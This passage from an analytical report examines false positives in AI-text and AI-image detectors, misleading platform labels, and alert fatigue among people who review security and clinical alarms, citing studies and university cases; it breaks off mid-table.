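The figures are also hard to reconcile. If 90% of the 6,000 referrals concerned AI, only 600 concerned anything else. Half of the confirmed breaches did not involve AI, so at most 1,200 breaches were confirmed in all. Together with the 1,500 dismissals, that accounts for at most 2,700 referrals and leaves at least 3,300 with some other outcome. Perhaps many ended in a warning or were still open, or investigators confirmed a different offence from the one first alleged. Otherwise the 90% figure is too high,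 as the university implied in its response.

The evidence of how ACU treated particular students is better. Madeleine was in the final year of a nursing degree and applying for jobs when the accusation arrived. ACU took six months to clear her, and in the meantime her transcript read "results withheld". She believes this was partly why she didn't get a graduate position. Outsiders can't check this, but an employer could easily have passed her over for applicants with complete transcripts.

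A paramedic student produced dozens of pages of evidence after Turnitin marked 84% of his essay as AI-written. When he asked what other evidence the university had against him, it sent him the same essay without the highlighting. ACU staff also asked students for their internet search histories, a practice that Broadley said had stopped.

Broadley said that ACU immediately dismissed any case in which the Turnitin score was the only evidence, but ABC's documents indicate that the university regularly relied on the score alone. Both could be true if ACU dismissed these cases as soon as someone reviewed them. Students could still wait months for a review, and ACU blamed delays on the number of referrals and a shortage of staff. It stopped using the detector in March 2025, after knowing about problems with it for more than a year.

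### Distress and defensive writing

*New research shows students experience extreme anxiety when accused of academic misconduct* (Curtis and White, 2026) reports on a survey that asked 771 students at two Australian universities whether they had ever faced a misconduct investigation. Twenty-two had, and they completed a questionnaire about their depression, anxiety and stress during the investigation.

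More than half of the 22 students who had been through misconduct procedures reported extremely severe anxiety, compared with about 2% of the general population. Half reported severe depression symptoms, and only three scored in the normal range for depression, anxiety and stress. Curtis and White compared these scores with those of more than 1,000 students who had not been through such procedures, and with norms from more than 2,000 Australian adults.

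The study covers every kind of misconduct, not just AI use, and some of the 22 may have been guilty. It therefore measures how it feels to be investigated, rather than falsely accused. An innocent student might suffer more because of the injustice, or less because they expect to be cleared.

The difference from the general population is much too large to be chance, since a random group of 22 adults would on average contain fewer than one person with anxiety that severe. But the proportions are rough. If half of 22 people have severe symptoms, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 28% to 72%. Student Voice AI's *Students recalled severe distress during misconduct proceedings* (2026) adds that these are remembered feelings, not diagnoses, and that the study can't prove how much of the distress the investigation caused. People in the comparison groups presumably weren't recalling one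 of the worst periods of their degree. Curtis and White are still confident that the allegations were the most likely cause, which seems reasonable. One student whose case took about six weeks had to move back home because of anxiety.

Far more students fear being accused of cheating with AI than are accused. *Student Generative AI Survey 2026* (Stephenson and Armstrong, 2026) polled 1,054 full-time undergraduates in the UK in December 2025. When asked what made them less likely to use AI for their studies, 42% chose the risk of being accused of cheating, down from 53% a year earlier but still the most common answer.

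The question didn't distinguish between true and false accusations. Someone who would like to hand in a chatbot's essay but fears getting caught would also choose this answer, and in that case the fear deters cheating. The written comments more clearly describe a fear of false accusation. One student described "the anxiety of avoiding certain words in essays" in case they set off a detector, and another worried constantly despite never having used AI to write an assignment. Several students raised this fear, but the survey doesn't report what share of students change how they write.

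Students who avoid unusual words to prevent a false flag may not succeed. Replacing an unusual word with a plain one could make an essay look more like AI. Simpler vocabulary had that effect with the detectors that Liang and colleagues tested, although today's commercial tools may give different results.

Suspicion can also lower a student's marks without any accusation. The University of Sydney cites a 2025 study by Kofinas and colleagues in which markers sometimes gave genuine student work a lower grade because it seemed "too perfect". Such a student has nothing to appeal against, because nobody has told them that their marker suspected AI.

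### What missed cheating costs

Universities can't avoid these harms by ignoring AI use, because more students are handing in AI text. The share of UK students who said they had put AI-generated text directly into assessed work was 3% in 2024, 8% in 2025 and 12% in 2026. Not all of this was cheating, since some courses now require students to use AI, and 15% of students in the 2026 survey considered it acceptable to put AI text directly into their work. But some students who broke the rules probably didn't admit it when surveyed.

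Honest students notice when classmates gain from using AI. Stephenson and Armstrong quote one who complained that these classmates were "scoring higher for not even doing their own work". Some experimental evidence supports the complaint. The University of Sydney describes a 2024 study in which Scarfe and colleagues secretly submitted AI-written answers to take-home exams in five modules at a UK university. Markers missed 94% of them, and on average the AI answers scored half a grade boundary higher than real students' work. AI models have improved a great deal since then.

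If grades decide who gets a scholarship or a place on a master's course, each undetected cheat near the cut-off can displace someone honest. That loss is as real as the harm from a wrongful accusation, but the person who suffers it never finds out, so the press doesn't cover it. Most of the harm from undetected cheating is also spread thinly. *Making AI work for students* (2026), a report by England's university regulator, the Office for Students, warns that unsupervised work completed with AI endangers the credibility of degrees and gives students less reason to learn. This harms every graduate a little, including those who cheated.

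The harm cheating does justifies trying to prevent it, but using a detector is justified only if it reduces cheating enough to outweigh the harm to students it wrongly implicates. The Office for Students also reports that detectors don't identify AI use consistently or reliably. It prefers secure assessment, such as closed-book exams and presentations in controlled conditions.

### Why universities dropped or kept detectors

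Some universities disabled AI detection early. Vanderbilt University's *Guidance on AI Detection and Why We're Disabling Turnitin's AI Detector* (2023) criticized Turnitin for switching the feature on with less than a day's notice and without explaining how it worked. At the 1% false positive rate that Turnitin then claimed, about 750 of the 75,000 papers Vanderbilt submitted in 2022 would have been wrongly flagged if students had written them all. The following month, Oregon State University disabled the tool after testing it, and its *Turnitin AI Detection Disabled* lists false positives among the reasons. The University of Cape Town followed in 2025. Daily Maverick's opinion piece *Turning off AI detection software is the right call for SA universities* (2025) welcomed that decision because false positives had made students afraid.

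Washington State University cancelled its contract in February 2026. Davis calculated that a 1% false positive rate would mean about 1,485 wrong flags among the 148,547 pieces of work that Turnitin checked in autumn 2024. If AI had written 12% of that work, the figure would be about 1,307, since only human writing can be wrongly flagged.

According to the memo, 33% of the AI cases before the university's hearing boards between 2023 and 2025 ended in a finding of "not responsible" because an instructor had submitted a detector's result with no other evidence. Since these cases were decided on a lack of evidence, the figure doesn't show how many of the accused students were innocent.

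Staff objected to the decision in a faculty forum post, *Turnitin AI Detection Cancellation and Faculty Support for Identifying Unauthorized AI Use* (2026). They argued that the university already prohibited instructors from relying on a detector alone, so it was scrapping the tool over a use it had forbidden. Some had found the score helpful as a first check that prompted them to compare a submission with the student's earlier writing. They also asked how the university had measured the student distress that Davis mentioned. The published reply agreed that staff should have had more warning but included no data on the distress.

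The staff have a point about the rule, but the hearing-board figure suggests the rule wasn't enough. Even if most instructors followed it, those who didn't still put students through hearings.

The University of Melbourne has kept Turnitin's detector for much the same reason the Washington State staff gave. Its deputy vice-chancellor told Farrago that the tool only flags work for further review, and that staff must consider other evidence before they report anyone. Adelphi went further and told the court in the Newby case that Turnitin was "reliable, accurate and an important tool". But Turnitin itself warns in its documentation against using a score as the sole basis for action against a student, according to Mount Royal University's *Advisory*. Since July 2024, the company has replaced scores from 1% to 19% with an asterisk because false positives are more common in that range.

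Using the score as a first check works only if the second check is independent of it. The University of Sydney, which has never given its teachers a detector, argues that the second check often isn't independent. A teacher who has just seen a high score may look for formulaic phrasing or flawless grammar and treat it as confirmation, even though those same features may have produced the score. Comparing the essay with the student's earlier work doesn't fully solve this, because students' writing is supposed to improve. An independent check also takes time. A Melbourne tutor told Farrago that markers are paid for 30 minutes per essay, while a proper investigation of possible AI use takes about two hours. At that rate, investigating 1,307 wrong flags would take more than 2,600 hours.

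Other universities have left Turnitin for reasons unrelated to accuracy. Arcadia University suspended AI detection in June 2026, mainly because new contract terms would have let the company train its AI on student papers. Luckhurst reports the same objection at Southampton in *Southampton dumps Turnitin over use of students’ work to train AI*. The number of universities that no longer use the detector therefore doesn't show how many found it unreliable.

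Switching off a detector doesn't stop teachers from suspecting students. Davis cites research in which even people experienced with AI wrongly flagged 4% or more of human texts, a higher rate than Turnitin claims for its software. Without a detector, a teacher may rely on a hunch, which is harder for the student to challenge than a score. That is why Sydney also tells markers to resist their instincts about how a student produced a piece of work, and lets students use AI in any unsupervised assignment.

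Supervised exams avoid most of these disputes, but they also burden honest students. A few respondents to the UK survey complained that their exams and assignments had become harder because of AI. Staff at Washington State pointed out that some courses can't easily move to in-person assessment or cut back on writing, and they were particularly worried about online courses.

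## Image detectors and AI labels applied to real pictures

Photographers can face much the same suspicion as students. A detector may wrongly flag a real photograph because of how a phone or website processed the file. A social media platform may also label a photograph as AI because the photographer used an AI tool to retouch a small part of it. That label can be accurate and still lead viewers to think the scene never happened.

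### What image detectors look for

Image generators leave traces that people can't see. Many generators build a picture by enlarging a coarse version of it, which leaves unnatural patterns in the fine detail, and some detectors look for these patterns. Other detectors test whether a picture came out of a particular program. Most of today's generators first produce a compressed version of a picture, then use a decoder to turn it into pixels. Pandey (2026), in *Déjà VAE*, describes how a detector can exploit this:

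1. Compress the picture and decode it again.
2. Use a neural network to measure how similar the copy is to the original.
3. Flag the picture if the similarity is above a threshold.

A generated picture barely changes, because it has already come out of such a decoder. A real photograph usually changes more. Pandey's score is:

score = −log(1 − similarity)

A similarity of 0.99 gives a score of 4.6, and 0.999 gives 6.9. The logarithm spreads out the scores of copies that are all very close to their originals.

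The trace depends heavily on the exact decoder. Pandey set the detector's threshold so that it flagged 5% of real photographs as generated. The detector then caught 94–100% of the images from four versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion when it used the generator's own decoder, but only 7–42% when it used a near-identical version. If a detector uses the wrong decoder, its failure to flag a picture is therefore weak evidence that the picture is real.

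Some detectors instead learn what real photographs look like and flag anything that differs too much. In WashU's *Model uses real image to train AI to look for fakes* (2026), one developer calls this approach a "deviation from reality". It makes a detector less dependent on the traits of one generator's images, but it can also flag real photographs that are unusual.

### Why a missing watermark proves little

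Some AI companies mark the pictures their tools make so that people can identify them. Google's SynthID hides a signal in the pixels. AI tools and some cameras can also attach a signed record under a standard called C2PA. A mark from an AI tool is good evidence that the tool made or changed the picture. The lack of one is much weaker evidence that the picture is real, because many fakes never had a mark and others have lost theirs.

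Tan and colleagues point out that people can run some generators on their own computers without adding a watermark, or remove a watermark by having a second AI model repaint the picture slightly. A screenshot of a picture doesn't keep its C2PA record. University at Buffalo's *Meta AI image detector fails to identify some of its own cropped AI images* (2026) describes a Reuters analysis in which Meta's detector missed some pictures from Meta's own AI after Reuters cropped them.

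Platforms also fail to label many of the marks they receive. LeeYouk (2026), in *Unspectacular Feed*, cites an audit of Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube by Rijsbosch and colleagues. The platforms labelled only 61% of test uploads that carried standard marks, and 33% of the deepfakes that experts had identified. Suppose that 30% of the pictures in some setting are fake, and that a platform labels a third of the fakes and no real pictures. The probability that an unlabelled picture is real is then:

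0.70 / (0.70 + 0.30 × 0.67) ≈ 78%

The missing label raises the probability only from 70% to 78%.

### How processing makes a real picture look synthetic

When someone posts a photograph, the social network usually converts, resizes and compresses it. The common JPEG format compresses images in blocks of 8 × 8 pixels, and strong compression can make the block edges visible. *Pay Less Attention to Deceptive Artifacts* (2025) warns that detectors can easily mistake these edges for signs of forgery.

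Compression can change a detector's scores for real pictures more than for fakes. *Must You See Fakes to Catch Fakes?* (2026) measured how compression with WebP, a common image format, changed a detector's scores. In two versions of the detector, compression raised the average "fake" score of real pictures by 0.90 and 1.10 standard deviations but hardly changed the scores of generated pictures. If the scores of real pictures follow a bell curve and the threshold originally flagged 5% of them, these shifts would raise that share to about 23% and 29%.

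A correction brought the real pictures' scores almost back to normal. But it also lowered the scores of compressed generated pictures by 1.03 and 0.80 standard deviations, so the detector would probably miss more fakes.

Blur causes a similar problem for detectors that decode a picture a second time and compare the copy with the original. A blurred photograph has little fine detail to lose, so the copy is very similar and the detector may flag the photograph as generated. Pandey tested this with slightly blurred real photographs from three collections. AEROBLADE, an earlier detector of this type, flagged 48%, 25% and 23% of the photographs in the three collections, at thresholds meant to flag 5% of unblurred ones. Pandey's own version flagged between 1% and 6% because it compares more abstract features of the two pictures.

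Developers can reduce these errors by including blurred real photographs in a detector's training data. One of Pandey's detectors was trained on real photographs, decoded copies of them that stood in for fakes, and blurred photographs labelled "real". It flagged 4% of blurred photographs in one collection as fake, compared with 40% when trained without the blurred examples, but the version trained without them did catch more fakes.

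Processing a picture can make a detector miss fakes as well as flag real pictures as fake. Resizing and re-saving pictures lowered the detection rates of Pandey's trained detectors by about 19–27 percentage points. In *Fusion Under Component Failure*, a combination of five detectors misjudged 106 of 2,000 pictures (66 real and 40 fake). The misjudged pictures were more heavily compressed, with a median of 0.26 bytes per pixel compared with 0.36 for the others. Compression removes the fine detail that three of the five detectors relied on, which can cause both kinds of error.

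Phone cameras may add to the problem before anyone posts the picture. *Deepfakes* (2025) argues that modern phones compute photographs rather than take them, since they merge several exposures and enhance the result. Some now use generative AI for digital zoom and night shots. *Addressing Image Authenticity When Cameras Use Generative AI* (2026) notes that this can invent detail, usually just sharper edges or textures, but in an enlarged face it can subtly change the person's appearance.

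### Testing detectors on phone photographs

The largest test on phone pictures used 12 detectors and 9,115 photographs from the web. In *LAION-Mobile*, von Stryk and Keuper (2026) counted a picture as real if a camera had captured a physical scene, however much the phone had processed it. They identified phone photographs from the camera details stored in each file, so a few may not have been genuine.

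They set each detector's threshold so that it misclassified equal shares of the real and fake pictures in a separate test set. They did this once with pictures from ProGAN, an old image generator, and once with a modern mixture. The table shows how many of the phone photographs five of the detectors flagged at these thresholds.

| Detector | Flagged with threshold set on old AI pictures | Flagged with threshold set on modern AI pictures |
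|---|---|---|
| UnivFD | 0.2% | 39.1% |
| CNNDetection | 10.5% | 17.4% |
| IAPL | 2.1% | 89.3% |
| Effort | 3.6% | 91.3% |
| AEROBLADE | 94.6% | 51.5% |

UnivFD flagged either almost none of the photographs or well over a third of them, depending only on the threshold the researchers set. At the modern threshold, false positive rates across all 12 detectors ranged from 17% to 91%.

None of the detectors separated modern AI pictures from real ones well, so these rates need careful interpretation. At a threshold where the false positive rate equals the miss rate, a detector that guesses will flag half of all real pictures. UnivFD gave a fake a higher score than a real picture only 60% of the time, so we would expect it to flag roughly 43% of real pictures at this threshold. It flagged 39% of the phone photographs, which doesn't suggest that they are especially hard. But IAPL and Effort flagged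 about 90%, far more than guessing would, so they tended to score phone photographs as more synthetic than the real pictures in the modern test set.

Phone processing may not explain the false positives. *Deepfakes*, which Keuper co-wrote, predicted that heavier processing would cause more of them. But when von Stryk and Keuper compared phones with heavy AI processing and phones with none, only two detectors had a higher false positive rate on the heavily processed photographs. Four had a lower rate, and six showed no clear difference. They suggest that newer phones remove some of the noise that certain detectors mistake for signs of AI. The prediction could still hold for current phones, because only 212 of the 935,399 pictures in the full collection were known to come from phones released in 2021 or later.

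### Other error rates on real pictures

The software half of the legal-evidence study by Tan and colleagues was much more reassuring for owners of real pictures. Four general-purpose AI models, GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3-VL, flagged none of its 200 real photographs. Each model answered "real", "synthetic" or "unsure", so there was no numerical threshold. With 200 photographs, the actual false positive rate could still plausibly be as high as about 1.5%.

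The models achieved this by rarely labeling images as synthetic, and they caught only 32–58% of the fakes. Their stated confidence was not a useful guide to their accuracy. GPT-5.1 was right 65% of the time when its confidence was 5 out of 7, but only 29% of the time when its confidence was 7.

Tan and colleagues also ran three specialised detectors at a threshold of 0.5. These flagged at most 2.5% of the real photographs but caught only 0%, 1.2% and 9.2% of the fakes. A program that called every picture real would have done just as well as UnivFD, which caught none, so a low false positive rate alone doesn't show that a detector works.

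Not all general-purpose AI models lean towards labelling pictures "real". In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.8 labelled 68% of real portraits as AI. The models and pictures differed between tests, so the rate from one test may be a poor guide to the rate in another.

Working for the news-rating company NewsGuard, Blachez, Rubinson and Chomnalez (2026) tested five commercial AI image detectors in *Leading AI Image Detection Tools Mislead Online Users*. They took 15 authentic photographs related to the war between the US and Iran and had AI tools make two new versions of each, one with better lighting and a blurred background and one that changed the picture's meaning, for example by showing a missile hitting a ship. They counted a picture as flagged if a detector rated it at least 50% likely to be AI-generated.

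| Tool | Authentic photographs flagged | Lightly edited versions flagged | Versions with changed meaning flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hive | 0% | 27% | 60% or 73% |
| Sightengine | 0% | 27% | 33% |
| AI or Not | 7% | 87% | 100% |
| ZeroGPT | 20% | 80% | 93% |
| ScamAI | 40% | 93% | 80% |

The article gives two figures for Hive in the last column: nine pictures, which would be 60%, and a rate of 73.33%.

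These rates are rough because they come from only 15 photographs. ScamAI's actual false positive rate could plausibly be anywhere from 16% to 68%, and even the tools that wrongly flagged none could have a rate as high as 18%. The table still shows that a low false positive rate isn't enough, because Hive and Sightengine, which wrongly flagged no authentic photographs, also missed the most pictures whose meaning had changed.

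ZeroGPT's chief executive told NewsGuard that resizing, compression, unusual lighting, high contrast and blur can all cause false positives, and that pictures from war zones often have several of these qualities. Detectors may therefore be least reliable on the pictures people most want to check. DIYPhotography's *This Is Why We Still Can’t Trust AI Image Detectors 100%* describes a February 2026 New York Times test in which some tools questioned or flagged a real photograph from the Israel-Hamas war.

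The lightly edited versions are harder to judge. When someone asks an AI tool to improve a photograph's lighting, the tool may redraw much of the picture. A flag can then correctly indicate AI use even though the picture still shows a real event. Blachez and colleagues think a similar edit, a blurred background, led Hive to flag the café video of Benjamin Netanyahu.

### Meta's "Made with AI" label

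Meta began putting a "Made with AI" label on pictures in May 2024 and soon found that it was appearing on photographs with only minor AI edits, according to Partnership on AI's *How Meta updated its approach to direct disclosure based on user feedback*.

Instagram put its "Made with AI" label on some of the light paintings that the photographer Eric Paré made on the Uyuni salt flats in Bolivia. Light paintings are long-exposure photographs in which a moving light draws a shape. Paré had also posted a picture of the back of his camera that showed one of them was real (PetaPixel, *Instagram's 'Made With AI' Tag is Inaccurate, Misleading, and Needs to Go*, 2024). Pete Souza, a former White House photographer, got the label on a photograph of a basketball game and said he couldn't remove it (Mishra, *Meta marks real images as 'Made by AI' on Facebook and Instagram*, 2024).

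Meta applied its "Made with AI" label based at least partly on signals that editing software had left in the files. After Instagram put the label on an ordinary beach photograph, the photography site PetaPixel investigated which edits triggered it in *This is What Makes Instagram Flag Your Photo as ‘Made With AI’* (2024). According to Engadget's *Meta changes its labels for AI-generated images after complaints from photographers*, using Photoshop's generative fill on a "tiny speck" was enough to trigger it. Meta states on a help page that a picture may carry such a signal even if an editing tool used AI only to change its size or colour.

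The signals were often accurate, since an AI tool had changed the file, but the label "Made with AI" was misleading because it suggests that AI created the whole picture. A rule based on these signals also affects honest people most. A photographer who leaves the file's records intact gets the label, while someone who wants to deceive others can remove those records by taking a screenshot.

Meta changed the label's wording to "AI info", which users can click for details. The new wording implies less about a retouched photograph, but it is the same whether someone removed a speck or invented a scene. Meta is now under pressure to label more. In *AI-Generated Video in Israel-Iran Conflict* (2026), the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, called for better detection tools, more information about where pictures come from and better labels. If Meta labels more pictures without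 a better rule for small edits, it will probably mark more real photographs too.

Photographers may also be unable to appeal if a detector is wrong, a complaint made in PhotoWorkout's *Guilty Until Proven Innocent*. But some accusations start with real AI use. An artist LeeYouk interviewed described a backlash against an animator who had used AI only to adjust colours.

### What AI labels do to belief

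People tend to treat an AI label as a sign of falsehood, though it only describes how something was made. Altay and Gilardi found that labelling news headlines as AI-generated reduced trust in them, even when the headlines were true or written by people. Readers assumed that AI had written the whole article. Li and Yang, however, found that labels did not significantly affect how accurate or credible people thought articles were.

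*AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt, 2025) reports a British experiment in which 3,861 adults saw a news article about universal basic income. For about half of them, the article ended with a statement that ChatGPT had generated it. This label slightly lowered the article's perceived accuracy, by 0.16 points on a five-point scale, and made people less interested in the policy. It did not change their support for the policy or their general concern about misinformation.

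The label had less effect on people who had first read a short explanation of generative AI. Wang and colleagues had expected the opposite. The experiment took place in mid-2024, when many participants had heard little about generative AI, so the effect may be smaller today.

Labels can also affect reactions to real faces. Eiserbeck and colleagues showed people genuine photographs and described some as AI-generated. When viewers believed a smile was AI-generated, their early emotional response to it, measured from brain activity, was much weaker. Their responses to angry faces did not change.

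In *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026), Mitrevska, Donat and colleagues recorded the brain activity of 30 people as they viewed real and AI-generated faces labelled "Made with AI", "Made by a human" or not at all. Wrong labels seemed to produce a slightly larger response of a kind linked to reassessing what one sees. The estimated difference was 0.17 microvolts, with a plausible range from −0.02 to 0.36, so there may have been no effect. This estimate also combined real faces labelled as AI with AI faces labelled as human, and brain activity doesn't show what people believed.

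### Do labels make unlabelled pictures more trusted?

If a platform labels some pictures, people may assume that it has checked the rest. Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025) tested this in *That's another doom I haven't thought about* with 1,354 people in the US and the European Union. Each person judged whether the claims in 24 social media posts were true. Half of the posts had real photographs and half had AI-generated pictures, and half of each kind made true claims.

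A control group saw no labels, and another group saw labels on all the AI pictures. In the last group, a third of the AI pictures had no label and a third of the real photographs wrongly had one. The table compares the two groups that saw labels with the control group. The changes in odds are approximate because they come from the paper's rounded results.

| Picture and claim | Change in the odds of a correct answer when some posts have labels |
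|---|---|
| AI picture, false claim | Up 24% |
| AI picture, true claim | Down 20% |
| Real photograph, false claim | Down 14% |
| Real photograph, true claim | No significant change |

People rejected more false claims with AI pictures, but they also rejected more true ones. False claims with real photographs, most of which had no label, became more believable. This matters because old or misleadingly captioned photographs are a common form of misinformation. Overall, people became slightly worse at telling true claims from false ones (d′ fell from 0.47 to 0.41).

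This experiment suggests that AI labels make people trust unlabelled pictures more. But belief in true claims with real photographs did not rise significantly, so the labels did little to reduce over-suspicion of genuine content.

Research on text has produced mixed results. Altay and Gilardi found that labelling some headlines did not affect trust in unlabelled ones. But research on warnings about false stories has found that unlabelled stories gain credibility, even after researchers explain how the labelling works. Höltervennhoff and colleagues suggest that pictures and text may affect people differently. They also told participants that the platform had a system for labelling AI pictures, which may have led participants to draw conclusions from a missing label. The British experiment can't resolve the disagreement because it measured general concern about misinformation, not belief in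 unlabelled articles.

It is less clear how much a wrong label reduces belief in a real photograph. People in the third group saw only two wrongly labelled real photographs with true claims. They judged true claims with real photographs slightly less accurately than the group that saw correct labels, but the difference was not significant. A wrong label probably does reduce belief, given how people reacted to labels on AI pictures, but this experiment was too small to show it.

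Viewers are unlikely to notice when a real photograph has the wrong label. Among those who saw only correct labels, 49% thought some real photographs had been wrongly labelled, compared with 53% of those who did see wrong labels.

More detailed labels might help viewers distinguish a retouched photograph from an invented scene. LeeYouk built an experimental social media feed in which creators credit their use of AI. They can mark the parts of a picture that AI changed, explain why and attach the original. Viewers can inspect these credits, see the creator's record of past disclosures and blur the AI-made parts.

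Fifteen creators and 15 viewers tried the feed with pictures related to the US-Iran conflict. Creators said the credits helped them explain their work, and viewers said they became more aware of partial AI edits. But viewers who approved of a disclosure did not always trust what the picture showed. That can be sensible, since a creator can be open about an edit and still be wrong about the event. The study had too few participants to show whether credits would reduce wrongful suspicion on a real platform.

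Creators may also have little reason to give such details. LeeYouk cites 13 experiments by Schilke and Reimann in which people who disclosed using AI were trusted less. One creator in LeeYouk's early interviews had used AI to make magazine pictures fit a layout but never disclosed it. The creator considered the edits minor and worried that viewers who saw an AI label would assume the whole post was AI-generated and scroll past.

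## How false alarms wear down the people who check them

Universities and social media platforms often ask a person to check what a detector flags. This protects honest people only if the reviewer looks at each flag properly, which is hard to keep up when most flags turn out to be wrong. Alert fatigue, the decline in attention among people who receive many false alerts, can also let real threats through. *99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022) describes a 2013 case in which attackers broke into the network of the US retailer Target to steal customers' card data. Target's recently installed $1.6 million detector detected the malware, and a security team in Bangalore passed the alarm to colleagues in Minneapolis, who did nothing. They may have been skeptical of the detector, but nobody has shown that this was the reason.

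### How a more suspicious monitor can catch less

When a monitor raises many false alarms, the people who check them trust each alarm less. They respond more slowly or skip some checks, including checks on real alarms. *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (2023) cites laboratory studies in which researchers told operators that an alarm was right 25%, 50% or 75% of the time. The operators acted on roughly that share of alarms. When they had no way to check an alarm, they tended to act on nearly all alarms or ignore nearly all of them.

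Suppose that 100 of 10,000 items are fake, and that reviewers act on a monitor's flags in proportion to its precision, the share of its flags that are correct. One monitor flags 80 of the fakes and 20 genuine items. A more suspicious one flags 95 fakes and 495 genuine items.

| Monitor | Fakes flagged | Genuine items flagged | Precision | Fakes stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 80 | 20 | 80% | 64 |
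| Suspicious | 95 | 495 | 16% | 15 |

The suspicious monitor has the higher detection rate, but the reviewers stop fewer than a quarter as many fakes with it.

The example assumes that reviewers can't tell real alarms from false ones. If they can, the suspicious monitor may still do better. In this example, it would if reviewers acted on more than 64 of its 95 real alarms, or about 67%. The harm from false alarms therefore depends on how well reviewers can pick out the real ones while also handling the false ones.

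### An experiment with intrusion alarms

*A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* tested this with 52 volunteers, recruited through computing courses and mailing lists at an American university in 2019. They played junior security analysts. Each alarm reported that somebody had logged in from two cities, such as Seattle and Moscow, too quickly to have travelled between them. Participants could look up typical travel times and other guidance, then decided whether to escalate the alarm to a senior analyst. Some alarms could have an innocent explanation, such as a mobile device or a virtual private network, which can make a user appear to be in another country.

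One group saw 25 real attacks and 25 false alarms, while the other saw 7 real attacks and 43 false alarms, so 86% of the second group's alarms were false. The researchers excluded one person who failed an attention check, which left 25 people in the first group and 26 in the second. The table gives each group's median.

| Measure | 50% false alarms | 86% false alarms | Statistically significant difference? |
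|---|---|---|---|
| Real attacks escalated | 83% | 86% | No |
| Escalated alarms that were real attacks | 80% | 33% | Yes |
| Time to judge all the alarms | 13.4 minutes | 18.8 minutes | Yes |

The two groups were also nearly the same in their share of correct decisions (about 75%), their confidence, and their ratings of effort, frustration and other aspects of workload.

The drop in precision looks like evidence that false alarms made people worse at the task, but the different mix of alarms explains most of it. The first group made about four correct escalations for every wrong one. If people behaved in exactly the same way with 7 real attacks and 43 false alarms, the ratio would be:

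4 × 7/43 ≈ 0.65 correct escalations for every wrong one

That is a precision of about 39%, close to the second group's median of 33% and its average of 42%. Judging from the average scores, both groups escalated roughly a quarter of the false alarms they saw. One participant in the second group said they escalated doubtful alarms "so that a threat would not go unnoticed", but the group doesn't seem to have become more suspicious overall.

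The extra time is better evidence of harm. People in the second group took 21 seconds per alarm on average, compared with 16 in the first. They may have become more careful, or had too few examples of real attacks to learn what one looked like. False alarms may also take longer to judge, because the reviewer has to find the innocent explanation. Comparing times for real and false alarms would help settle this, but the paper doesn't do so.

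The experiment also does not rule out that false alarms harm detection. Average detection was 78% in the first group and 69% in the second, although the median was higher in the second. By a rough calculation, the results are compatible with anything from a 21-point fall to a 3-point rise. The session lasted under an hour and participants never learned which of their answers were right, so they had little chance to become tired or to learn that most alarms were false. An earlier experiment on phishing emails by Sawyer and Hancock found that people missed more threats when threats were rare, but only when 99% of the emails were harmless.

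### Alarms that are correct but harmless

Real security teams may well face a rate that high. Alahmadi and colleagues surveyed 20 security staff, and 14 agreed that their tools often produced false positives, while 2 disagreed. Twelve found the number of alerts overwhelming and 4 did not. The "99%" in the paper's title is a remark by a lead analyst, one of the 21 people they interviewed, rather than a measurement. The analyst said that 99% of alarms were false "but we still have to look at them". One survey respondent put the share of real threats at 1 in 100 alerts, and another at 50 in 200.

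The interviews showed that many of these alarms are correct. For example, a tool may report that a computer runs an outdated version of Java, which attackers could exploit. If the company knows this and needs the old version for its business, nobody will act on the alarm. Analysts called such alarms "benign triggers", and Alahmadi and colleagues conclude that most of the 99% were of this kind.

Other alarms are mistakes. One analyst had a customer who sold a product called a drop table, apparently a piece of folding furniture. "Drop table" is also a database command that attackers use to delete data, so every sale set off an alarm. The analyst couldn't switch the rule off, because a real attack might use the same words.

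A better detector would help with the furniture, but to stop the alarms about outdated Java, the company has to tell the monitor which known conditions to ignore. The distinction may also explain why an earlier study by Kokulu and colleagues found that security staff did not consider false positives a significant problem. If they counted only the detector's mistakes, they might have reported few, even if they spent their days checking alarms that turned out not to matter.

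Some reviewers have an incentive to pass on too many alarms. Analysts who monitor other companies' networks told Alahmadi and colleagues that they were afraid not to report something because they could look incompetent or face fines. The customer then receives the false alarms.

### Right answers for the wrong reasons

Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026), in *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, tested 12 full-time analysts at a security operations centre (SOC) in German-speaking Europe. Using their usual tools, the analysts had 30 minutes to judge six cases from their own centre's records, of which two were real threats and four were false alarms. They also had to explain each verdict.

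The analysts got 60 of the 72 verdicts right, but correctly explained only 22 of those 60. In one case, a developer's ordinary work had set off the alarm. Eleven analysts correctly called the alarm false, but only one could explain why. Some said afterwards that it had simply felt normal.

When nearly all alarms are harmless, an analyst who judges them by what feels normal will have a good record until something dangerous looks routine. In the study, analysts gave 24 verdicts on real threats, recognizing the threat in 19, wrongly dismissing it in four and leaving one blank. They were right about false alarms slightly more often, in 41 of 48 verdicts. These numbers are too small to show that the analysts leaned towards dismissing alarms, and the study didn't measure fatigue or vary the number of false alarms.

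The count also depends on what "false" means. Moosmann and colleagues scored an alarm about a routine Windows connection check as false, but they say in a footnote that the machine should never have made that connection, and call the alarm "a true alarm". If it was, the nine analysts marked correct for judging it false had missed a real problem.

Many analysts blamed missing information for their difficulties, but nearly everything they asked for was in the logs or the centre's database, and they had struggled to find it in time. A shorter queue might therefore improve their decisions even if they trusted every alarm.

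### Too much work or too little trust

People can ignore alarms because they are overloaded or because they have learned that the alarms are usually wrong. Hiring more staff would help with the overload, but new employees would also learn to distrust unreliable alarms.

Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) tried to separate these causes in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*. They studied 112 doctors and nurse practitioners at clinics in and around New York. Over three and a half years, the clinics' software showed them more than 1.2 million reminders about care such as vaccines and cancer screening. For each measure, the table compares how often clinicians above and below the median accepted a reminder.

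| Measure | Accepted by clinicians above the median | Accepted by clinicians below the median |
|---|---|---|
| Patients seen per year | 20.7% | 21.7% |
| Visits per year | 21.8% | 20.6% |
| Reminders per visit | 15.8% | 26.7% |
| Share of reminders that were repeats | 17.0% | 25.4% |

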